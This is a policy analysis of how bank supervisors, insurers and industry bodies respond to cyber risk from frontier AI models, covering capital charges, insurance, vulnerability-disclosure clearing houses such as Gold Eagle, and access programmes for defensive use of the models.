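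American Banker's *Banks get operational risk relief in Basel proposal* presents the plan as relief for these banks, and quotes a director of Better Markets who thinks it "misses the mark". The Bank Policy Institute (2026), which lobbies for large banks, complains of an increase. Both descriptions are defensible. The new charge would be well below what the banks' own models produce under an older method, but that method rarely determines how much capital they need. The method that usually determines it has no separate charge for operational risk, although the Federal Reserve's stress tests add a buffer that accounts for such losses. The agencies estimate that their capital and stress-test proposals together would raise the requirement for operational risk by about 14.9%.

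Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has good reasons for leaving out past losses. According to ORX, it argued that operational losses are mostly small but occasionally enormous, that rare events predict other rare events poorly, and that old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes. These arguments apply strongly to AI-driven attacks, because a bank that escaped serious harm before 2026 may not have faced an attacker with these tools. The authority also objected that the multiplier rises too slowly after very large losses, as the second attack in the example shows. It prefers to set extra requirements bank by bank.

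### Extra capital for individual banks

A supervisor can require a bank to hold more capital than the formula requires if it thinks the formula misses some of the bank's risks. This is called a capital add-on. In principle, a supervisor could impose one on a bank that is slow to patch security flaws, before anyone exploits them.

No supervisor appears to have announced a capital add-on for AI-driven cyber risk. Buch's letter to euro-area banks doesn't mention one. In November, the ECB (2026) announced that it was keeping capital requirements "broadly stable" for 2027. Walker reported that the annual review preceding this announcement found deficiencies in technology and cybersecurity at most banks. Some existing requirements may still cover part of the risk, because a supervisor can count weak technology controls in its overall judgement of a bank without publishing how much capital they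 account for.

Supervisors have used add-ons after ordinary technology failures. In 2023 the Monetary Authority of Singapore raised the operational-risk requirement of DBS, the country's largest bank, after repeated outages of its digital services. The same year, Australia's Prudential Regulation Authority made the health insurer Medibank hold an extra A$250 million after criminals stole its customers' data. Supervisors therefore have the power to impose add-ons, but in both cases they used it after the harm had occurred. To act earlier, a supervisor would need evidence that a bank was unusually exposed, such as data on how long it takes to patch and restore its systems. Few supervisors yet collect this data systematically.

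### Cyber insurance

Insurers usually sell cyber cover for a year at a time, so a premium can reflect new information much faster than a ten-year average. Before quoting, they typically ask how a customer controls log-ins, keeps backups and installs patches. A bank with better defences may therefore pay a lower premium before any attack has happened, which is impossible under the capital formula.

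Premiums rose steeply in 2021 and 2022 after a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment. They then fell as insurers competed for customers. These swings make it hard to isolate the effect of frontier AI. Insurers have only a few months of claims since Mythos Preview, and a low premium may reflect competition between insurers rather than a customer's low risk.

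Shared software creates a more serious difficulty because one flaw can lead to claims from many banks at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 banks for €50 million each, and each has a 2% chance of a claim in a year. The insurer will pay an average of €100 million a year. If the attacks are independent, it will usually face a few claims a year and can pay them from premiums. If all the banks are vulnerable to the same flaw, it will pay nothing in most years but €5 billion in about one year in fifty. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year, and it has to charge for that capital or limit its cover.

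Insurers often limit the cover. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude the gravest state-backed attacks, such as those that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many policies also exclude failures of power or telecommunications networks. These exclusions keep ordinary cover affordable, but a bank may be uninsured in the kind of widespread disruption that worries supervisors most. Frontier models could also cause more disputes over claims, because when criminals can use a model to run an attack that once required a government's resources, it is harder to tell from the skill involved who was responsible.

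The British authorities' advice on insurance, as summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2026), doesn't specify how much cover is appropriate or which exclusions are acceptable. A board would learn most by asking its insurer whether the policy would pay if one flaw in a shared supplier's software stopped many banks at once.

Insurance can also lower a bank's capital requirement. Where the requirement depends on past losses, a bank may deduct insurance payments it has received from those losses, but not payments it still expects. In the example, a payment of €200 million cuts the increase after the attack from €196 million to about €122 million. A long dispute over a policy exclusion would delay that benefit.

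### Loan terms

AI risk could also affect who gets a loan. Buch's suggestion that banks reconsider their lending policies falls outside the six areas that the action plans must cover, so banks don't have to report whether they have done so. In her letter, Buch also doesn't specify which borrowers the ECB has in mind.

One likely concern is that a borrower will itself be attacked. A manufacturer that can't ship goods for a month may miss its loan payments. Suppose a bank lends a company €10 million, estimates a 2% chance of default each year and expects to lose 40% of the loan in a default. Its expected loss is €80,000 a year. If the company's poor security raises the chance of default to 2.5%, the expected loss rises to €100,000, and the bank should charge about 0.2 percentage points more interest.

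An extra €20,000 a year might persuade the company to fix a few cheap problems, but not to replace an old computer system. On a loan of €100,000, the extra charge would be €200 a year, much less than the cost of a proper security check. Banks therefore have little reason to examine small borrowers' defences closely. If a bank instead refused to lend to whole industries, it would also turn away well-protected companies, which could borrow from a competitor.

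AI can also threaten a borrower's business without any attack. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at the ECB's forum in Sintra in June, Adrian (2026) noted that the share prices of some software companies had fallen sharply, partly because AI may disrupt their business models. A bank that lends to such a company for seven years has to judge whether customers will still need the company's product.

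Banks also increasingly use AI in lending decisions, which can distort loan prices. Adrian, of the IMF, reported that banks see generative AI as a tool to help loan officers process information. He expects more automated lending over time, but warned that a model that works well in normal times may behave differently when defaults rise. A lender could then make thousands of similar loans before discovering that it had charged too little.

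Criminals also target lending systems. Elderson (2026), in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, described a case in which criminals used AI-generated identities to create thousands of fake customers and obtain loans, costing the bank millions. The bank needs better identity checks to prevent this kind of fraud, because raising interest rates doesn't help when the criminals never intend to repay.

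### What investors pay for AI companies

Supervisors' warnings about AI valuations concern the ordinary financial risk that investors have paid too much, and companies have borrowed too much, in expectation of profits that don't arrive. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described the valuations of AI-focused technology companies as stretched. In November 2026 the ECB's Cornelia Holthausen warned that rapid advances in technology pose several risks to financial stability, according to Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026).

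Adrian's assessment in June was more balanced. Valuation pressures in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had been around the 95th percentile of their historical range earlier in the year but had eased to near the 80th. Profits had kept beating expectations. He did not think the boom looked like a classic bubble, because investors were still distinguishing between companies, paying high prices for shares in some chipmakers while selling shares in parts of the software industry.

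Adrian was more concerned about debt. The largest cloud and technology companies borrow about half of what they spend on AI infrastructure from credit markets, and the chips and data centres they buy may become obsolete before they have repaid the debt. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for ten years, repays it in equal yearly amounts and buys chips that last five years. When it needs new chips, it still owes $5 billion for the old ones. This is manageable if customers keep paying well for AI services, but Adrian said they might not because of free open models and competition among the leading developers.

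Even without a cyberattack, banks can lose money if AI companies fail to repay loans, or if the companies' falling share prices hurt the banks' other customers. Conversely, a developer's valuation can rise because its new model is better at writing code, even if the same skill makes attacks on banks cheaper. Investors would lower the valuation to account for harm to banks only if they expected the developer to pay for it through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. A high valuation is therefore weak evidence that the developer's products are safe for the financial system.

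### Why private prices fall short

A bank bears only part of the loss when an attack stops its services. In 2023 ransomware hit the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. Elderson recalled that the attack disrupted settlement of US government bond trades, and that the bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations. The bank had plenty of capital, but the disruption still affected others in the market. The European Union's three financial supervisory authorities warned that AI-related disruptions lasting several days, or affecting several institutions at once, could harm the wider economy, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

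Economists call such costs to others external costs. Adrian and colleagues cite earlier research on them to argue that public intervention is necessary, because the level of cybersecurity that is most profitable for a firm may differ from the level that is best for society.

Suppose an attack would cost a bank €500 million and everyone else €2 billion. A new defence costs €30 million a year and cuts the yearly probability of the attack from 4% to 2%.

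| Expected yearly cost of an attack | Without the defence | With the defence | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the bank | €20m | €10m | €10m |
| To others | €80m | €40m | €40m |
| To everyone together | €100m | €50m | €50m |

The defence is worth buying for society, because it costs €30 million and saves €50 million, but it saves the bank only €10 million. Even perfectly informed directors who cared only about the bank's profits would therefore turn it down.

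The loss multiplier barely changes this. If this is the same bank as in the capital example, the attack would raise its capital requirement by €196 million for ten years. If capital costs the bank six percentage points more than borrowing, that increase would cost about €12 million a year, or €117 million over the decade. The defence makes the attack two percentage points less likely, which is worth about €2.3 million a year to the bank. This raises the bank's total benefit to only a little over €12 million, and the benefit remains €10 million where supervisors fix the multiplier at one.

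Insurance doesn't close the gap either. If an insurer would pay €200 million of the bank's loss and charged the same premium with or without the defence, the bank's saving would fall to €6 million. If the insurer cut the premium by the full reduction in expected claims, the bank would save another €4 million, bringing its saving back to €10 million. Insurance against customer lawsuits could bring some of the cost to others into the bank's calculation, but many people harmed by a market disruption will have no claim against the bank.

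The figures are invented, and real banks have reasons to spend more than this calculation suggests. Customers may leave after a bad outage, managers may lose their jobs, and supervisors may impose penalties. These risks narrow the gap, but they are unlikely to closely match the cost to others, especially when many banks fail together and customers can't tell which were careless.

### Capital charges or required spending

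In the example, the defence costs the bank €20 million a year more than the bank gains from it. A supervisor could close that gap by imposing a capital add-on of about €330 million and removing it once the defence was working. At the same assumed cost of capital, holding the extra capital would cost the bank about €20 million a year. The main attraction of pricing the risk is that the bank could also look for a cheaper way to achieve the same protection.

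The strongest objection to capital add-ons is that capital doesn't keep a bank running. Elderson said that a bank with ample capital and liquidity can still fail if it hasn't prepared for operational shocks. Capital pays for losses after an attack and may reassure depositors, but it can't restore an account database. An add-on imposed after an attack may also come when the bank needs its money for repairs.

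Setting the right charge is difficult too. Nobody knows whether a particular bank's yearly risk is 4% or 2%, and the ten-year loss record doesn't help much. An inaccurate charge could push banks towards whatever the supervisor measures.

Banks also say they already hold enough capital. The Bank Policy Institute calculated that the American proposal and the stress tests together would make eight of the largest banks hold operational-risk capital equal to 20.9% of their revenue. Their losses in 2008, the worst year on record, were 15.5% of revenue. The institute therefore wants the agencies to apply the lowest coefficient, 12%, to the whole business indicator, which would cut the banks' risk-weighted assets by $272 billion. The comparison shows that the two requirements overlap, but it's a poor guide to AI-driven attacks. Many of the 2008 losses were legal costs from the financial crisis, and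 a total for eight banks can hide a loss that would overwhelm one of them.

Requiring banks to spend on security deals with the cause more directly. If the supervisor in the example ordered the bank to install the defence, the probability of an attack would fall without any calculation of capital costs. Adrian and colleagues recommend a mild version, in which supervisors assess whether a bank spends enough on security, testing and recovery for its size and importance. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) similarly prioritises strong resilience standards and supervision of how disruptions spread.

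But requiring a bank to spend money on defence doesn't guarantee that it will be better protected. A bank can spend €30 million on software that its staff don't have time to configure, and report that it met the requirement. The supervisor may also choose the wrong product, or keep requiring one that attackers have learned to evade. If the defence in the example cut the probability only from 4% to 3.5%, everyone together would save €12.5 million a year, and the order would waste more than half of the €30 million. A fixed minimum would be especially hard on small banks.

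A supervisor can avoid some of these problems by requiring results instead of spending. It could set maximum times for patching internet-facing systems and restoring critical services, test whether banks meet them, and let each bank decide how to do so. Some banks might need better staff, and others new equipment or independent recovery systems, which can be expensive. The limits would have to allow more time for patches that are unsafe to install quickly, or banks would cause outages by rushing to comply.

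The supervisor could then support the requirement with a capital add-on for any bank that repeatedly missed its limits. The add-on would be large enough to make further delay more expensive than the repair, and the bank would lose it after passing a new test. The supervisor would only have to check whether the bank had become faster at patching, not estimate the exact probability of an attack. This would still leave out defences that protect many banks at once, because one bank's patching time doesn't show whether anyone has looked for flaws in the software they all share.

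## Who builds the shared defences

A bank can patch its own servers, but it can't repair the operating systems and open-source code it shares with thousands of other organisations. Software makers and volunteers do that work, often after an AI developer, a security researcher or another bank has told them about a flaw. Bank supervisors can order a bank to install a patch, but they have little authority over most of these people and usually can't order anyone to write one.

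### One flaw from discovery to repair

Some flaws that AI models find are very old. Crisanto and colleagues mention that Mythos Preview reportedly found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls run on. Suppose a model finds a similar flaw in an open-source library, a package of ready-made code that anyone may use. Volunteers maintain the library, a commercial supplier has built it into a remote access gateway, and 200 banks use the gateway.

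The security team at one of these banks finds the flaw while scanning the library with an AI model. Anthropic, which developed the model, also searches important software for flaws and might have found it first, but nobody was required to look for it. A supervisor can ask a bank whether it scans its own systems, but no bank owns this library.

Someone then has to check that the reported flaw is real and new. Maintainers of open-source software have had to deal with many false reports written by AI. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, as calling the worry about false reports "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at telling real flaws from false ones. Duplicate reports are still a nuisance. If 30 banks scan the same library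 with the same model, its volunteer maintainers may receive 30 reports of one flaw, unless a cyber agency or clearing house merges them first.

The next step is confidential disclosure, in which the bank tells the volunteers privately and they decide who else should know before they publish a repair. Suppose they publish the repair on day 10, and attackers use it to build an exploit within hours. If the gateway's maker learns of the flaw only that day and needs three days to prepare its own update, banks receive the update on day 13. A bank that takes four days to install it is exposed until day 17, or for seven days. If the volunteers instead tell the gateway's maker in confidence on day 5, it can also release its update on day 10, and the bank is exposed for only four days. Telling the banks early could save more time, but every extra recipient might leak the flaw before a repair exists.

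The volunteers may write the repair themselves or accept one from the bank, but nobody can make them hurry, whereas a commercial supplier is bound by its contracts. From late 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will also require makers of commercial digital products to supply security updates, though it largely exempts volunteers. Repairs are often late, and in March the security firm Mandiant reported that patches arrived on average seven days after the exploits.

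The bank then tests and installs the update. It has to scan its systems again to confirm that the flaw is gone, because other products may contain old copies of the same library. At this point the supervisor can demand evidence and penalise the bank for failing to act. America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can set binding deadlines for civilian federal agencies, but the law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that these generally don't apply to private companies.

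| Participant | Discovery and validation | Disclosure and repair | Installation and confirmation | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Supplies the model and may search for flaws itself | Reports what it finds; may suggest a repair | Offers tools for testing the repair | Its users, by restricting access |
| Software supplier or volunteers | Check whether the report is right | Write and publish the patch | Tell users which versions are affected | Almost nobody |
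| Bank | Searches its own code and shared software | Reports the flaw privately | Tests, installs and scans again | Suppliers, as far as its contracts allow |
| Industry body | Passes on signs of attack | Circulates warnings under agreed limits | Helps banks coordinate their timing | Nobody |
| Cyber agency | Validates reports and merges duplicates | Puts finders and suppliers in touch | Warns users and advises on priorities | In the US, mainly civilian federal agencies |
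| Supervisor | Asks whether the bank searches for flaws | Usually has no part | Examines the bank's records and tests | The bank |

A supervisor who wants this flaw fixed sooner can put pressure on all 200 banks, but faster patching rules for banks wouldn't remove any delay that comes from a few volunteers. The volunteers need help checking reports and writing fixes, and someone has to pay for that help.

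### CMORG and FS-ISAC

Britain already had a standing body for joint work between banks and authorities, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG). An executive director of the Bank of England chairs it jointly with UK Finance's managing director of resilience. According to Crisanto and colleagues, it aims to include at least four wholesale banks, four retail banks, four market infrastructure firms and two insurers. The Treasury, the FCA and the NCSC also take part. According to UK Finance's *Financial sector publishes its collective view systemic risks*, the member firms are among the country's most systemically important. They send senior executives who can commit their firms' staff and money, but CMORG can't give orders to any firm.

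Much of CMORG's work predates Mythos Preview. It keeps a shared register of the sector's main risks and oversees a plan for responding to incidents that affect the whole sector. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* describes an exercise in which firms and authorities rehearse that plan. CMORG's AI Taskforce published guidance on generative AI in May 2025, according to FS-ISAC's *CMORG AI Taskforce Publishes AI Guidance* (2025).

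CMORG held a webinar on frontier AI on 14 May 2026, and the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury recommended it in their joint statement the next day. CMORG published written guidance in June. It advises firms to agree on emergency repair procedures in advance, to add other protections where they can't patch at once, and to treat AI systems as if they had privileged access, the kind normally reserved for administrators (Financial Institutions News, *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance*, 2026).

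The advice on working together matters most for shared software. CMORG wants firms to talk to suppliers early and to plan for coordinated patching across connected systems. If one bank changes how its payment system encrypts messages and another doesn't, payments between them may fail even if the first bank installed its update correctly. Banks and market infrastructure firms therefore sometimes have to agree on when to make the change. A supervisor who examines one bank at a time is poorly placed to arrange the timing.

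A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) describes the guidance as a practical baseline against which firms can check their current capabilities, and CMORG expects it to evolve. The guidance is voluntary, but a British bank would be unwise to ignore advice from a group that its supervisor helps to run. CMORG has so far produced advice and exercises. These help banks prepare, but they don't show whether banks now fix shared flaws any faster.

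The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a non-profit organisation that financial firms own and fund through membership fees. It works across borders and deals mainly with live threats. A bank that notices a new kind of intrusion can report it, and FS-ISAC can warn other members in an advisory without naming the bank. Members use the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of labels, to show how far recipients may share information. Information marked "red" is for named recipients only. Anyone may read a document marked "clear", such as CMORG's 2025 guidance.

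These labels let banks share information quickly, without negotiating a confidentiality agreement each time. But FS-ISAC can't make a bank act on an advisory, and an advisory doesn't repair the software. An advisory helps most when a patch or another protection already exists and banks need to know that attackers have started to exploit the flaw.

### Gold Eagle

The United States has also tried to coordinate the earlier steps. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearing house for software flaws, in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the clearing house, called Gold Eagle, was announced on 14 July. That was 12 days after the deadline, but The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that Gold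 Eagle was already operating by then.

AI developers, open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure, including banks, can join Gold Eagle voluntarily. Reports of flaws enter through VINCE, a platform run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled confidential disclosure for decades. Software sorts and ranks the reports, and the centre's analysts decide which ones to take up with suppliers. Gold Eagle is also meant to tell suppliers, government agencies and infrastructure operators about confirmed flaws and repairs more quickly. It doesn't replace existing channels. Wiley notes that researchers should keep using VINCE for ordinary reports and a company under attack should still report the incident separately.

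Gold Eagle appears to have no power to make a supplier write a patch or a bank install one. It may also be short of money. The White House (2026) said that the initiative uses the government's existing authorities and resources. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size and that reports could wait for weeks or months. Even a small shortage can cause such delays. If analysts can check 40 reports a day and 50 arrive, 600 will be waiting after 60 working days, and a new report will wait 15 working days.

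Critics also object to the Treasury's leading role. Moussouris argues that researchers and suppliers have built up trust with CISA and the CERT Coordination Center, not with the Treasury. One reason to involve the Treasury anyway is that large banks were among the first users of Mythos. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, thinks the government doesn't need to step in because the private sector is doing well. But he also wants the government to hire more staff for CISA, which Congress gave this coordinating role and the administration has cut back. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, would also put more resources into existing arrangements.

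Some of these critics have a commercial interest, since their companies sell security services or run their own coordination projects. Yet Lorenc, whose company has such a project, thinks the government has an important role in telling people about flaws and how to respond. Officials may know which industries hostile states and criminals are about to target, which a volunteer who maintains a software library usually doesn't. Gold Eagle is therefore more likely to be useful for deciding which flaws to fix first than for finding them. Moussouris expects independent researchers to keep scanning whatever they like, and thinks avoiding duplicate scans by government agencies is a more realistic aim.

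There are few results to judge. The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank reports, but gave no figures. A month later, experts still couldn't say how much it would achieve. Moussouris wants the government to record a baseline now so it can later measure whether the clearing house has helped. Suitable measures would include the time from report to patch and the share of duplicate reports. The number of reports would be a poor measure, because it can rise while repairs get slower.

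### Task forces in Asia and Australia

Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore have each set up groups in which supervisors and industry discuss frontier AI. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority led the creation of a task force in which public and private experts exchange threat information. The Authority is also working with banks on a new way to test how well they respond to and recover from attacks. Members of Singapore's task force also share ways to use AI for defence. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore separately advises organisations of every kind in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*.

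Japan's Financial Services Agency has gathered a wider group, which Crisanto and colleagues report includes financial institutions, technology firms, government agencies and the central bank. Technology firms can help repair a shared product, whereas a group of only banks and supervisors can mostly plan how to install the repair. But the group's stated aim is a common understanding of the threat, which is more modest than fixing code together.

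The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority has asked organisations with early access to frontier models to share vulnerability information and defensive lessons with their peers. This could help many banks that don't have access. But the request is voluntary, so an organisation can keep useful findings to itself.

### Which banks got the models first

Anthropic and OpenAI decided who could use the strongest models to search for flaws. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview, started on 7 April with partners that included JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Nvidia. More than 50 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. American officials met the heads of large banks the same month. Such a meeting can warn a bank about a threat, but the bank still needs access to a model to search its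 own code.

It made sense to begin with software makers because when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every bank that installs the patch benefits, including those without access to Mythos Preview. But software makers can't find flaws in the programs a bank has written for itself, or mistakes in how it has connected its systems. The bank has to look for those itself or hire someone with access.

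On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Japan. Crisanto and colleagues list the New York Stock Exchange, the payment messaging network Swift and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among those that gained access. Many European organisations therefore waited eight weeks longer than JPMorgan Chase. The delay made the ESRB's complaint about unreliable access reasonable, and the US export control in June strengthened it.

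The delay is less clear-cut if OpenAI's models are included. The similarly capable GPT-5.5 was open to the public only 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. A European bank could use it, but its safeguards could block legitimate security work, because a request for a working exploit can look much the same whether it comes from someone testing a bank's defences or someone planning to rob it.

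OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it introduced in February and extended to GPT-5.5 on 7 May. Security staff who have proved their identity face fewer restrictions on authorised defensive work. OpenAI also offered a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and later planned to extend it to European businesses, governments and EU bodies. OpenAI says this version is meant to refuse fewer legitimate security tasks than the ordinary model, not to be much more capable. For many European banks in May, then, getting permission to use a model's full abilities was harder than finding a capable model.

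Each developer's approach has a weakness. Anthropic's selection of users limited access to a dangerous model but left out most banks. Identity checks can admit many more defenders, but a verified employee may misuse the model, or a criminal may steal that employee's account. A developer can watch for unusual activity, but misuse can be hard to distinguish from the daily work of penetration testers, whom banks pay to break into their systems.

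Access is also less useful to a bank that can't keep up with repairs. On 2 September the FCA published a review of several firms' preparations. According to Crisanto and colleagues, it found that the discovery of flaws was speeding up faster than firms' ability to respond. TLT's *Frontier AI and cyber resilience* reports that the Bank of England published an article on harness engineering the same day. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work. Free advice on building one can help banks that have a model but no AI specialists, though it won't give them more people to test patches.

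The European Union is trying to reduce its dependence on developers' decisions. The European Commission plans to be able to evaluate AI models for cyber risks in 2027 and to work with the Union's cybersecurity agency on a secure platform for testing AI in this field. European authorities could learn more about a model's abilities this way, but the plans wouldn't oblige an American developer to give European banks early access.

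### The software industry's own projects

Technology companies and open-source groups have started several projects to find and repair shared flaws. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, the Linux Foundation created Akrites, and Chainguard created Athena. The Open Secure AI Alliance has announced AI tools that look for flaws, assess whether attackers could exploit them and help patch them, according to Wiley. These groups have an advantage over banks and governments because they know many of the people who maintain the code, and some of the groups employ maintainers.

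Having several projects also creates a coordination problem. If a bank finds a flaw in a library, it could tell the volunteers, the maker of the product that contains the library, one of the industry projects, Gold Eagle or FS-ISAC. Telling all of them wastes time and increases the risk of a leak, but telling only one may leave a supplier uninformed. Lorenc expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order" for every flaw. He and other organisers hope to work with the government's clearing house and each other.

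In most cases, whoever finds a flaw should tell the person who can repair the code, and that person should decide with a coordinator which other suppliers need to know before publication. Banks should hear about the flaw once they can install a patch or protect themselves in another way. If attackers are already exploiting it, banks need to know sooner, because they may have to switch off the affected service before a patch exists.

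Business leaders have also publicly supported joint efforts. More than 100 companies signed a letter in August, and Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has backed an industry group. Such support can bring in money and skilled people, but signing a letter requires very little of a company. The number of engineers it assigns to repairing shared code would be a better sign of commitment.

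### Banks that benefit without paying

Shared defences attract free riders, who use what others have paid for. Suppose it costs €2 million a year to thoroughly search the library in the earlier example and help its volunteers with repairs. If this saves each of the 200 banks €100,000 a year, they save €20 million in total. No bank would pay €2 million alone to save €100,000, but all would gain by paying €10,000 each.

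If half the banks refuse to pay, the other half owe €20,000 each and still gain well over that amount. Contributing is worthwhile as long as at least 20 banks do it. A joint project can therefore survive some free riding, but every bank would rather let the others pay, and the project won't start if too many wait for others to go first.

A very large bank might save €3 million by itself and so decide to pay the whole bill, which would protect everyone else for free. But it would choose which software to search, and it would start with its own. Programs that only small banks use would get less attention, although one flaw in them could affect hundreds of banks.

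Getting firms to contribute information poses the same problem as getting them to contribute money. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that the clearing house's effectiveness will depend on whether companies will share what they discover. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US immigration agency, thinks participation could be one of its biggest challenges. UK Finance's older *Resilient banking sector* describes part of CMORG's task as ensuring "altruistic and rapid sharing of information" during an incident. Altruism may be enough during a visible crisis, but it is less reliable for months of routine searching.

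AI developers could give banks early access to a restricted model on the condition that they report any serious flaw they find with it in open-source code to the maintainers within a few days. This would make the Australian supervisor's request binding without a new law, because the developer could withdraw access from a bank that broke the agreement. The condition would have to exclude the bank's own private code, or banks might avoid the programme. Membership fees based on size could cover some of the cost of repairs, and public money could pay for analysts at bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center, whose work also protects organisations that will never join.

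### Secrecy and liability

A clearing house needs details of unrepaired flaws, which attackers also want. Moussouris calls a central collection "a juicy target for adversaries", who could break into one database instead of more than a thousand software projects and companies. In late 2026 an intruder gained access to some systems of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. The breach makes it harder for the Treasury to persuade companies that their secrets are safe with the government, although it is not evidence about the security of VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon runs.

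The government can reduce the danger by storing less. A clearing house could keep each working exploit separate from the description of the flaw, limit each analyst to a few cases, and delete details it no longer needs once a patch is out. It could also keep only a coded fingerprint of each report, which would still reveal some exact duplicates. But two people rarely describe a flaw in the same words, so analysts would still have to read many reports in full.

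Companies also worry that sharing could lead to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies some protection from liability when they share information about cyber threats and defences, and from antitrust claims when they cooperate with competitors on security. It also protects the confidentiality of the information and limits regulators' use of it for enforcement. In September Wiley advised companies to check whether these protections cover everything they might do through Gold Eagle. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

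Wiley suggests that contracts or government policies could provide other protection. Both are weaker than a law. If a bank and the government agree that the bank won't be liable for sharing information, a customer who never signed can still sue. Companies that run industry projects have to rely even more on contracts, because they can't change the law. A permanent act that clearly covered AI-discovered flaws would remove more uncertainty than better contracts could.

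In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI developers should be "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. A law could still protect a developer that promptly reports a flaw its model has found, while holding it responsible if the same model attacks a bank. Without that distinction, a developer's lawyers might worry that each report proves how dangerous the model is.

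### Admitting a weakness to a supervisor

A bank that reports a flaw in someone else's product usually has little to fear from its supervisor. Reporting is riskier when it also reveals that the bank still uses the flawed version in 300 places, or has no list of the affected servers. Other banks could learn from those details, but an examiner could also use them as the basis for a finding against the bank.

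This conflict exists in several of the shared bodies. CMORG's co-chair from the Bank of England is the Bank's executive director for supervisory risk, so British banks discuss common weaknesses with a senior official of their own supervisor. In the United States, the Treasury leads Gold Eagle, and the OCC is a bureau of the Treasury. Neither arrangement means that officials pass reports to examiners, but a bank's lawyers will consider the possibility, and a cautious lawyer can delay a report by several days.

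Supervisors have good reasons to join the groups that build shared defences, because they can see problems across many banks that the banks can't see at each other, and they can postpone less urgent demands during a crisis. In *Keynote speech at the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group 2025 conference*, Oakes (2025), speaking as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described collective action by industry and authorities as an important tool for dealing with the effects of disruption on the whole system. Banks might be more honest about their weaknesses in a group without supervisors, but that group would have less power to address them.

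FS-ISAC offers a partial remedy, because it doesn't supervise the banks that report to it and can remove their names. Removing names works well when many banks could have the problem, but badly when only one bank in a country runs a particular system, since others will guess which bank it is.

In American aviation, pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally imposes no penalty. A similar arrangement for banks could protect a bank from penalties if it reports a weakness promptly and repairs it by an agreed date. The protection would end if the bank missed that date, so a bank couldn't escape a penalty by reporting a serious flaw and then doing nothing about it. Nor would the protection cover harm to customers or weaknesses that the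 bank had deliberately hidden.

A supervisor may hesitate to promise this because it could later look lenient if the bank is attacked. But penalties work only for weaknesses the supervisor knows about, and examiners can't inspect every system. If the promise brings in many reports, the supervisor learns more about common flaws than it would from a few extra inspections.

### Small banks that can't pay

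The biggest firms dominate most of these arrangements. CMORG draws its members from the most systemically important firms, and a bank with three technology staff couldn't spare one for its meetings. Such a bank can read the guidance for free, but it may not have anyone who can monitor its systems at all hours, as the guidance in effect requires, or negotiate faster patches with a supplier.

AI could make some defences cheaper for small banks. A scan with a capable model may cost a few hundred dollars, much less than a week of a specialist's time. But the scan might report 80 possible flaws, and somebody has to work out which are real, which matter and how to fix them without stopping the bank's services. If each takes four hours, that's eight weeks of full-time work for one person.

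Crisanto and colleagues report that the US government's June executive order expands access to government cyber security tools for eligible infrastructure operators, including banks. In August, California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to help find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to incidents across state systems and critical infrastructure. These programmes will help small banks most if they provide people as well as software. A team of ten specialists who visited banks in turn, or took their calls during an attack, could help them more than another scanning tool.

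Small banks could also share the cost directly. If 40 banks each paid €25,000 a year, they would have €1 million for a joint security team. That would be enough for several specialists, who could test an update once and send the results to all 40 banks. The banks would have to use similar systems for this to work, and they would need to agree beforehand who gets help first if attackers strike several of them at once.

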